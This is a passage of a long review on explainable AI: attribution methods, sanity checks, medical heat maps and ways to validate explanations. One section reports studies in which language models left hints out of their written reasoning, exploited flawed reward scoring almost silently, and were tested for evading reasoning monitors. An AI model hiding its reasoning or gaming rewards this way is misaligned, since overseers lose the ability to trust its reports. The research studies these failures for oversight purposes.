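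Explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they had a plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. A convincing explanation of a network's output could mislead doctors in a similar way.

Defenders of testing can also argue that the pneumonia network, which rated asthmatic patients as low-risk, was correct about patients who got the usual care. The mistake would have been to use its prediction to decide who needed that care, because nobody had tested the network for that purpose. This is a fair point, but a readable rule alerted the researchers to the danger.

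Choosing a less accurate model because it is interpretable can also lead to deaths, and critics have called this preference a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to value interpretability. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time alone, 90% when they follow a black box, and 88% when they follow an interpretable model. If only half of them would use the black box, doctors overall would be right 85% of the time, so patients do better if every doctor uses the interpretable model. But this reply depends on what doctors actually do, and it is more about whether they use a system than whether the system is safe.

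A stronger objection to the drug analogy is that a network's reliability may not carry over to new settings as well as a drug's does. An aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, and people's bodies respond to it in broadly similar ways. The COVID-19 networks depended on details such as the style of the letters on an X-ray, which can change when a hospital buys new equipment. Drugs affect some groups of patients differently, but doctors usually have some idea of which differences to look for, such as age or kidney function, while few would have thought to look at the lettering on an X-ray.

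Defenders of testing can answer that the remedy is better testing, and that testing at new hospitals did expose the COVID-19 networks' flaws. Such testing is less useful against shortcuts that also work at the new hospitals. A network that partly infers COVID-19 from the patient's sex may stay accurate while giving the doctor no new information. A trial that measured whether patients fared better could reveal this, and advocates of the drug analogy recommend such trials. They therefore require more than accuracy, and their position seems reasonable for many medical uses.

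The analogy works less well in aviation. A trial with a few thousand patients can measure errors that affect one patient in a hundred, but no trial of practical length could confirm a rate of one failure in a billion flight hours. Also, a doctor can often stop a drug that is harming a patient, but a crew seconds from the runway has little time to correct an error.

### Explanation as a route to certification

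Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, give explanation a much larger role. They want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", and compare explanation to inspecting a structure. In their view, a model that has learned the real mechanism is more likely to work in conditions its test data did not cover. This matters most for rare events, such as structural failures, because there are few examples to test a model on.

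One proposal is to combine three kinds of evidence. Engineers would compare explanations with known physics, such as conservation laws, and examine how the explanations change in unusual or extreme conditions. They would also treat inconsistent explanations as a warning that the model is uncertain. These checks would leave a record for regulators to examine.

The proposal is most promising for problems with well-understood physics, such as the flow of air over a wing, where an explanation that violates a conservation law must be wrong about either the model or the world. No comparable law defines what a pedestrian looks like. Vinuesa and colleagues do not report any system certified this way, and they concede that explanations can create a false sense of understanding and themselves need rigorous validation. They would also keep performance tests, so they too consider explanations insufficient.

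### Which reading survives

Good evidence supports the claim that explanations are insufficient. Researchers missed the aeroplane padding while looking at heat maps, and two networks can have the same explanation for one patient but give different outputs for the next.

The claim that explanations are necessary is too strong as a general rule. Tests at new hospitals, edited images and shortcut detection can all reveal that a network relies on the wrong evidence without explaining an output, and doctors have successfully used treatments that nobody fully understands. The case for requiring explanations is stronger when testing cannot confirm the low failure rate that a use demands, or when every available test set may share the same flaw. Even then, it follows only that a team needs something besides test scores. That could be explanations, but it could also be formal verification, monitoring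 or a design that limits the damage when a network fails.

Explanations are useful but insufficient, and they are best produced early. Bach and colleagues recommended using heat maps while collecting data and choosing between models. A team that discovers a copyright tag at that stage can remove it or find more photographs. If the team discovers the tag after certification, it may have to retrain the model, and much of its evidence about the old one may no longer apply.

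## How can an explanation be wrong?

If a heat map of a horse photo highlights a copyright tag, an engineer can cut out the tag and run the model again. But if only the horse is highlighted, she has nothing obvious to cut out and has to rely on the map, which may be wrong. Some errors come from reducing a complicated network to a short description, while others come from particular methods and show up only in experiments. People can also make explanations misleading on purpose. Most of the well-known experiments date from 2018 to 2022, and other researchers have since challenged several of them.

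### A simpler explanation must differ from the model

Rudin argues that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original.

The two-input network gives a score of 0 to a patient with neither a visible lung edge nor a chest drain, and 1 to everyone else. A linear explanation, which has a constant and one weight for each sign, cannot match all four possible cases. To be right for patients with neither sign or only one, it needs a constant of 0 and weights of 1, but it then gives a patient with both signs a score of 2. If all four cases count equally, the best compromise is 0.25 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, which is off by 0.25 in every case. Adding a term for the combination gives x1 + x2 − x1x2, which is right in all four cases but is the network's rule in another form. With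 20 such inputs, an exact formula could need more than a million terms.

Rudin adds that if an explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. This seems too strong, because a doctor who knew which tenth was wrong could still use the rest. Also, some explanations don't try to reproduce the model. For example, "Removing the drain leaves this patient's score at 1" is short and exactly true. A doctor may wrongly conclude from it that the network ignores drains, but the statement is incomplete rather than false.

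An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin gives the example of an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its own model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the formula is secret.

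Mismatches of this kind seem common. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, the models' three most important columns differed in at least one place, and in 8.0% they had none in common. Each explanation could be faithful to its own model, but it would be a poor guide to the other.

Even an accurate saliency map shows only which part of an image mattered, not how the network used it. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog whose map for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as its map for "transverse flute". Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, which hides this problem.

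### What the impossibility theorems prove

People often use feature attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a popular group of methods, those that satisfy completeness and linearity, cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing. Completeness means that the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Linearity means that if a model only adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the share it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

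A network with one input is enough to show the difficulty. Let x be the brightness of a patch of an X-ray, with a baseline of 0, and suppose that x = 1 for this patient. Compare two networks:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 3x up to x = ½, then 2 − x

Networks A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the patient, so any complete method gives the patch a share of 1 in both. But making the patch slightly brighter raises A's score and lowers B's. In a third network, the score rises to ½ and then falls back to 0 at x = 1. The patch gets a share of 0, although small changes in its brightness still alter the score. The shares describe the whole change from the baseline to the patient, so they don't show how the score behaves near that patient, which is what the user is asking about.

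The main theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user wants to distinguish networks whose score rises with an input from networks whose score falls, and sees only the attribution. Let the sensitivity be the user's chance of recognising a falling network and the specificity the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the least favourable network of its type. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

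A user who relies on the attribution and recognises falling networks 90% of the time can be sure of recognising rising ones only 10% of the time. Someone who ignored the attribution and randomly answered "falling" 90% of the time would do equally well.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the input must be able to vary around its current value, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in the specified way inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks usually satisfy the second condition, since they can represent any piecewise linear function if they are large enough.

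This worst-case result doesn't show whether trained networks usually behave like B. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate input, so they are weaker evidence about maps in which people look at whole regions.

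Several options remain despite the theorems. All the methods tested recover a linear model correctly, and a gradient reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. An engineer can also change the input directly and run the network again. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the input does, and she wants to know whether changing one pixel by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. With n random changes, her chance of detecting this is at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92% after five runs. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar guarantee for ten pixels at once requires roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach works only when she has a specific suspicion to test.

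### Maps that survive random weights

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, destroying what the network learned should change the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this holds for saliency maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and comparing the maps at each stage with the originals.

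Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. Guided Backprop maps hardly changed, even when all the weights were random. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to 0 at each ReLU on the backward pass, which produces sharp, attractive pictures. These pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the Grad-CAM map, also failed.

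In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backprop's map still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

In the integrated gradients map, a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the positive and negative values had become scrambled. With signs included, the correlation with the original map fell to about 0 almost immediately. Someone who looked only at the strength of the colours would have missed the change.

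Critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but doubt that this test measures that dependence well. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the original images mostly contained one central object. A random network may also respond to that object's outline, so even a good method could produce similar maps for a trained and a random network. Yona and Greenfeld combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into single images and trained a network to name the object from a chosen group. Guided Backprop highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for untrained ones, so it passed the test.

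Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic flaw. Maps score well on the test if they change, so random noise can get an excellent score despite explaining nothing. Randomising the later layers also leaves part of the network's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. When Binder and colleagues instead blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the drop in the network's score, Guided Backprop did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which Binder had helped to invent.

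Later results are more encouraging for some methods. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, was sensitive to the weights. Newer methods that pass this test include the wavelet-based attributions in *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and the interpretable image network in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Noise would also pass, so passing rules out only one kind of failure. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may describe a bad model, which is why Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, call measures of faithfulness "only a first step".

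### Methods that disagree about one output

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

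The researchers defined measures for these concerns. Suppose one method ranks a defendant's age, past offences and sex as the top three inputs, and another ranks past offences, age and the current charge. Two of the three inputs appear in both lists, so the feature agreement is 2/3. Neither is in the same position in both lists, so the rank agreement is 0.

One study compared six explanation methods on tables, news text and photographs. For a network that classified news by topic, rank agreement among the 11 most important words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement, which ignores order, was higher, reaching 0.61 for two closely related gradient methods. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The methods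 also tended to disagree at least as much about neural networks as about simple linear models.

Defenders of attribution find this unsurprising. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that methods disagree because they calculate different quantities, as deletion and Shapley values did for the patient with both signs, so asking which one is correct usually makes no sense. They recommend reporting the choices behind an attribution, such as the baseline and what counts as an absent input. *GRANITE* (2026) tries to identify regions of the data where explanations agree, and to trace disagreement elsewhere to correlations or interactions between inputs.

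This defence is mathematically convincing, but it depends on users knowing which quantity they need. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either followed an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A hospital that picks its favourite heat map may get one that measures a different quantity from the one it needs.

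*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods give more similar results. This would reduce confusion, but it would not necessarily make the explanations correct. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) warns that methods that agree can all be wrong. For example, in the patient with both signs, the gradient and deletion both assign 0 to the chest drain, although the network does use drains.

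### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

An explanation could help safety most by revealing a shortcut that nobody had thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can do this by deliberately training flawed networks. In one experiment, networks estimated children's stage of development from X-rays of their hands, and the researchers added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as flawed if adding the tag, stripes or blur to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class associated with that feature in training, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

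They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 moderate. For the hand X-rays with a tag, the averages were:

| Method | Flawed network's map and a map of the tag alone | Sound network's map and a map of the tag alone | Both networks' maps, on images without a tag |
|---|---|---|---|
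| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The first column of figures is fairly encouraging, because the maps did highlight the tag when a network relied on it. The second is more worrying, because maps for a sound network also highlighted the tag to some extent, so an engineer might try to fix a fault that wasn't there. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave no sign of the flaw on images without a tag. This is only partly true for three of the methods, which had similarities below 0.4. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, that means the two networks' maps did differ. But an engineer usually has only one network, so couldn't make that comparison. All the methods did badly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

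In the study, 200 people also rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median for flawed networks was 4 without explanations. With SmoothGrad, TCAV or a list of influential training images, it was 3, the midpoint of the scale. When people knew about the possible shortcut in advance, only TCAV lowered the median further, to 2.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) responded that the similarity measure is unreliable. In their test, a heat map of pure noise scored 0.965, while an ideal one scored 1. They replaced the human judge with a classifier, trained it on explanations of 140 networks, and used it to identify which of 60 new networks relied on a shortcut. Using heat maps alone, it was right about 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square in the corner, 83% when it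 was a stripe and 72% when it was noise spread over the whole image. It was often right even when the images did not contain the shortcut.

The explanations therefore contained information that people tend to miss. However, the classifier had been trained on 70 networks with the shortcut it was meant to detect, and the images were simple computer-drawn shapes. A hospital facing an unknown shortcut has no such training set. The 2022 results also do not show that heat maps never reveal an unsuspected shortcut. Heat maps revealed one in the horse photographs, where it helped that the tag was visible and common.

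### Heat maps against radiologists' markings

One way to check a heat map in medicine is to compare it with what a specialist would mark. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) did this for seven saliency methods in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Radiologists outlined the signs of disease on chest X-rays, and the researchers measured how well the highlighted areas matched. Other radiologists marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods were significantly worse than the human benchmark. The gap for Grad-CAM was largest for small abnormalities and those with complex shapes, as one would expect from a method that stretches a coarse grid over the image.

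A poor match might be the fault of the saliency method, or it might mean that the network looks in the wrong place. The comparison cannot distinguish between these, because the radiologist marks where the disease is, and nobody has marked what the network used. The collapsed-lung network, with its possible reliance on chest drains, gives four combinations:

| What the network uses | What the map highlights | Matches the radiologist's marking? | Faithful? |
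|---|---|---|---|
| Lung edge | Lung edge | Yes | Yes |
| Lung edge | Drain | No | No |
| Drain | Lung edge | Yes | No |
| Drain | Drain | No | Yes |

The third row is the most dangerous case, because a convincing map hides a shortcut. Agreement with radiologists therefore measures plausibility more than faithfulness. But a doctor who uses a heat map to find a lesion cares where the lesion is, whatever the network based its answer on. Saporta and colleagues tested the right thing for that purpose, and the methods did poorly.

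Other medical networks have done better on similar tests. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM maps on 912 lung scans had an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' markings, where overlap is the area both regions share divided by the total area they cover. For two regions of equal size, this means they share about 84% of their area. Clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, at an average of 4.39 out of 5.

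The *PulmoX-Net* review included only images that the network had classified correctly. In nine of the 100, clinicians still found that the map highlighted something irrelevant, such as a marking on the image. Those nine deserve more attention than the average score because the network may have used the wrong evidence, or the maps may have misrepresented how a sound network reached its answer, and a plausibility score cannot be used to tell which.

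### Written reasoning that leaves out the reason

Language models can explain their answers in sentences, which are easier to read than heat maps and perhaps easier to believe. Researchers at Anthropic tested such explanations in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

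The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. An engineer who read only the reasoning would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

Models can also give misleading reasons without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* compared answers to pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering. A model can therefore look very faithful on one test and unfaithful on another. These models are now well behind the best, so the exact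 rates are mainly of historical interest.

*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial defence of relying on a model's written reasoning. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but when a task is so hard that the model has to work through it in text, the relevant steps are more likely to appear there. In the paper's experiments, models needed considerable help to hide such steps from another model checking their reasoning. This is a good argument for reading the reasoning behind long, difficult tasks. It is less reassuring about a quick medical judgement, where a single misleading word in a patient's notes might change the answer.

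Developers can also reward a model for mentioning the inserted words that changed its answer, as described earlier, but even a large improvement could leave many mistakes. Suppose the correlation between a word's influence and its mention reached 0.664. If half of the inserted words changed the answer and the model mentioned half of them, about one explanation in six would still omit an inserted word that changed the answer or mention one that didn't.

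## What would it take to validate an explanation method?

Validating an explanation method means showing by evidence that it is good enough for its intended use. Engineers can test a network that reads X-rays by comparing its outputs with radiologists' labels, but nobody can label the network's reasons in the same way. People need explanations because they can't follow the network's computation well enough themselves, and for the same reason they can't check an explanation against it.

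Human judgement is a poor substitute, because people recognise plausible explanations more easily than faithful ones. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019), in *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, studied networks that rate beers from written reviews. For one review, the only word that clearly mattered to the network's rating of the palate was "gorgeous". An explanation method called L2X ranked "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest and left "gorgeous" out of its top 13 words. A human judge could easily have marked this explanation as correct, because the highest-ranked words are sensible ones for judging a beer.

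Researchers have therefore looked for tests that a computer can score. All of these tests use a substitute for faithfulness that is easier to measure, and the substitute can fail to reflect how faithful an explanation is.

### Deleting and inserting inputs

If an explanation has found the inputs that matter, deleting them should lower the network's score, and keeping only them should preserve it. Let s(x) be the score for input x, and let R be the inputs that the explanation picks out. Two common measures are

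comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. These measures can conflict. For example, if a patient has both a visible lung edge and a chest drain, an explanation of the two-input network's score might name only the drain. The score stays at 1 whether we delete the drain or keep only the drain, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0. The explanation therefore looks worthless by the first measure and perfect by the second.

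A third measure, infidelity, also uses the sizes of the attributions. It adds up the attributions of the deleted inputs to predict how far the score will fall, and compares this with the actual fall:

infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

For the same patient, the gradient assigns 0 to both signs and integrated gradients assigns 0.5 to each. If the tester deletes one sign at a time, the gradient has a perfect infidelity of 0 and integrated gradients has 0.25. If the tester always deletes both signs together, integrated gradients has 0 and the gradient has 1. Which method scores better therefore depends on which deletions the tester chooses. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

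Testers often delete inputs one after another, starting with the highest ranked, and plot the network's score as it falls. A small area under the curve counts in the explanation's favour. Insertion starts from an empty input and adds the highest-ranked parts first. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, list several weaknesses of the deletion score. It is very sensitive to what replaces the deleted pixels, and it can mislead when inputs are correlated, because the network may use a remaining input in place of a deleted one. A method could also get a good deletion score by choosing pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, which lowers the network's score for the wrong reason. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that comparisons between methods may be unfair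 when testers remove more information under some methods' rankings than under others.

### Retraining after removal

ROAR ("remove and retrain") tries to solve the problem of unnatural images. The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Repeating this with more pixels removed shows how quickly accuracy falls, and a faster fall counts as evidence of a better explanation method. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, its accuracy should no longer fall just because the images look unnatural.

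However, ROAR tests a new network rather than the one that needed explaining. Suppose the original network detects collapsed lungs only by their drains, and the explanation method correctly highlights the drains. Once the tester removes the drains from the images, the new network may learn to use the lung edge and do almost as well. ROAR would then score this faithful explanation poorly, because it measures how much accuracy a retrained network loses without the highlighted pixels, not whether the original network used them. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since comparing seven methods at five levels of removal requires 35 rounds of training.

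### Stability when the model is retrained

Fel and colleagues also retrain networks, but to see whether explanations persist when the training data change slightly. They divide the images into five parts and train five networks, leaving out a different part each time. For each image, they compare the explanation from the one network not trained on it with the explanations from the other four. The two explanations in each comparison should be similar if both networks are right about the image and different if only one is.

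The distance between two explanations is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between their pixel rankings. One score, MeGe, summarises the pairs in which both networks are right:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance)

The other, ReCo, measures how well a cut-off on distance separates those pairs from the pairs in which one network is wrong. It ranges from 0 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation. On photographs of 50 kinds of object, the plain gradient had a MeGe of 0.40 and a ReCo of 0.20. RISE, which hides random parts of an image many times and records the network's scores, had a MeGe of 0.66 and a ReCo of 0.59.

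A method that ignored the network and just outlined objects would get a perfect MeGe, so ReCo is needed as well. Low stability can also come from the networks, since equally accurate networks may rely on different evidence. Fel and colleagues found that changing the network could help more than changing the explanation method. On a set of small pictures, SmoothGrad's ReCo was 0.15 with ordinary networks and 0.90 with networks whose output cannot change faster than their input. Both kinds of network were about 78% accurate, but ordinary networks can do much better on those pictures, so the result doesn't show that networks can give stable explanations without losing accuracy.

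Faithfulness can also vary with the data, so a method that passes a faithfulness check on one dataset may do much worse on another. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated one such check across many models with nearly equal accuracy. Explanations failed it about 6% of the time when the models predicted Californian house prices, and 20% to 26% of the time when they predicted wine quality from eleven correlated chemical measurements.

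### Networks with a known answer

A tester can also build a network whose reasons are at least partly known. Camburu and colleagues used networks with two parts, one that selects words from a beer review and one that calculates the rating from the selected words alone. An unselected word can still affect the rating by changing which words are selected. For example, the first part might select "very" whenever a review contains "very good", so that "good" affects the rating without being selected. To exclude such cases, Camburu and colleagues fed the selected words back in and kept only reviews for which the network selected exactly the same words again. They also required at least one word whose removal changed the rating by a tenth of the scale or more.

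Any method that ranks a word with no influence first has made a definite mistake. The three methods they tested did so at these rates:

| Rating | LIME | SHAP | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 4.2% | 4.7% | 6.6% |
| Aroma | 14.8% | 4.2% | 13.0% |
| Palate | 2.9% | 2.7% | 12.8% |

This is unusually clear evidence, because the networks had learned a real task. But only about 12% to 23% of the reviews met the conditions, and those reviews may have been easier or harder to explain than the rest. The test is also slightly unfair to LIME and SHAP, because their averages may give weight to a word that would have mattered if another had been missing.

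Planting a rule in the model gives more control. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) used text models with planted rules, including some that any one of several words could trigger. On those rules, 97% to 99% of the words that two versions of SHAP ranked highest were true triggers, compared with 64% to 66% for deleting one word at a time. LIME's share fell to 49% on the harder type of these rules. Deletion had the same problem on the two-input network.

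Some tests define the correct explanation by deletion. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) builds on a collection of computer-drawn birds made of parts such as beaks and wings. A wing's true importance is defined as the change in the network's score after a program removes the wing and restores the background behind it. This avoids unnatural images, and the training images include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird isn't unusual for the network. The researchers extended the idea to silhouettes, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested. But if either of two parts were enough to identify a bird, removing just one wouldn't change the score. Both parts would then have a true importance of 0, and SHAP would be marked wrong for assigning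 them any. Even when a network's workings are known, it has no single correct explanation until someone decides what the explanation should claim.

### Pando: hidden rules and false rationales

One practical way to validate an explanation method is to test whether its explanations help someone predict what a model will do. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of a small language model to follow hidden rules. Each model reads ten named facts about a case, such as a car's colour and horsepower, and answers yes or no. Its rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these facts. Every model they kept followed its rule in more than 95% of validation cases.

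They also controlled what the models wrote about their answers. They trained a third of the models to add a true rationale, a third to add a false one that named only facts the rule didn't use, and a third to give none. Without this control, a tool that examines a model's internals can look useful even when asking the model would have worked just as well.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then saw ten cases with a model's answers, usually together with one other source of information, and guessed the rule. Another language model used that guess to predict the model's answers in 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly, averaged over rules of all four sizes.

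| Information besides the ten answers | Models with no rationale | Models with true rationales | Models with false rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own rationale | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either side of each figure. True rationales helped most. False ones seem to have done some harm, although the drop of 1.9 points could be chance. The guessed rules are clearer evidence of harm, since they included the decoy facts 21.8% of the time, against 15.2% expected by chance. Among the tools that use the model's internals, only the gradient and a related method, relevance patching, reliably helped. Sparse autoencoders, which supply the dictionaries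 of concepts described earlier, did not, and neither did circuit tracing, which tries to follow a computation from one internal feature to the next.

To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' scores for facts about cars. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most 2% for the sparse autoencoders. Scores from several of the unsuccessful tools depended mainly on which fact was being scored, regardless of whether the model used it. An AI agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the predictions, but gained only one or two points over relevance patching.

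A simple program that never looked inside the models searched for decision trees that fitted the ten answers and combined their predictions by vote. It was correct 76% to 79% of the time, so knowing that the rule was a tree helped almost as much as using relevance patching, the best tool. When rules used four facts, relevance patching was only 61% correct, hardly better than always giving a model's more common answer. It was better at identifying the relevant facts than at predicting answers, partly because a prediction also requires the exact thresholds.

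Zhong and colleagues argue, reasonably but not with certainty, that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one. Other researchers had built the sparse autoencoders for the model before it learned the planted rules, so the dictionaries may have lacked suitable entries. An X-ray has no named facts, so a tool's success in Pando would be weak evidence that it could find a chest drain.

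### Rebuilding a model's predictions from an explanation

Selbæk and Hammer also judge explanations by prediction, but they need neither a planted rule nor a language model to read the explanation. If an explanation describes how a model uses the columns of a table, they argue, it should be possible to rebuild the model's outputs from it. They turn the explanation into one curve per column and add up the readings:

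g(x) = constant + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_p(x_p)

For a partial dependence plot, the curve for age shows the model's average output when everyone in the data has that age and all other columns stay the same. SHAP gives separate numbers for each patient, so Selbæk and Hammer sort them by the column's value and average them within 20 groups. They choose the constant but fit nothing else, so that a clever fitting procedure can't make up for a bad explanation. The score on new cases is

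R² = 1 − (average squared gap between g and the model) / (variance of the model's outputs)

A perfect copy gets 1, always predicting the average gets 0, and anything worse is negative.

In the two-input network, if all four kinds of patient are equally common, the average output is 0.5 without a drain and 1 with one, and the same holds for the lung edge. Adding up these curves gives the linear compromise described earlier, 0.25 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, which is off by 0.25 for every patient, so R² = 1 − 0.0625/0.1875, or two-thirds. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the signs. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when columns are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary. A tester can then tell a poor explanation from a model that no set of one-column curves could describe.

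The proof applies only when columns are independent, which they rarely are in real data. On 13 real datasets, 48% of the scores for the other methods exceeded the supposed maximum. SHAP had the highest average R², at 0.80, followed by partial dependence at 0.70 and LIME at 0.54. LIME's curves mostly had the right shape but the wrong size, and fitting a weight to each curve raised LIME's score to 0.76.

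Two controls help interpret these scores. When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, all the averages fell below zero, so the scores depend on what the explanations contain. They also made curves directly from the model's outputs, without using an explanation. With fitted weights, these curves scored 0.78, compared with 0.82 for SHAP, so SHAP added something, but most of its score could be obtained from the outputs alone.

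Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy while revealing nearly as much as the interpretable model would. On the yes-or-no tasks, a predictor rebuilt from SHAP had an average AUC of 0.895, compared with the 0.917 reported earlier for the black boxes and 0.900 for the additive model. For a safety-critical use, the same figures could support the opposite conclusion, because the black boxes' advantage apparently comes from interactions, which the SHAP curves leave out. A doctor with the curves would understand about as much as she could from the additive model, but she couldn't check the behaviour that produced the extra accuracy. Only one of the four kinds of black box was a neural network, and all the data were tables, so neither conclusion can be extended to images.

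### Testing the tests

Choosing a measure of explanation quality is difficult. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 such measures. They also cite several studies that found many widely used measures unreliable. According to Sarpong and Commey, the explanation method that ranks highest on one measure often ranks last on another.

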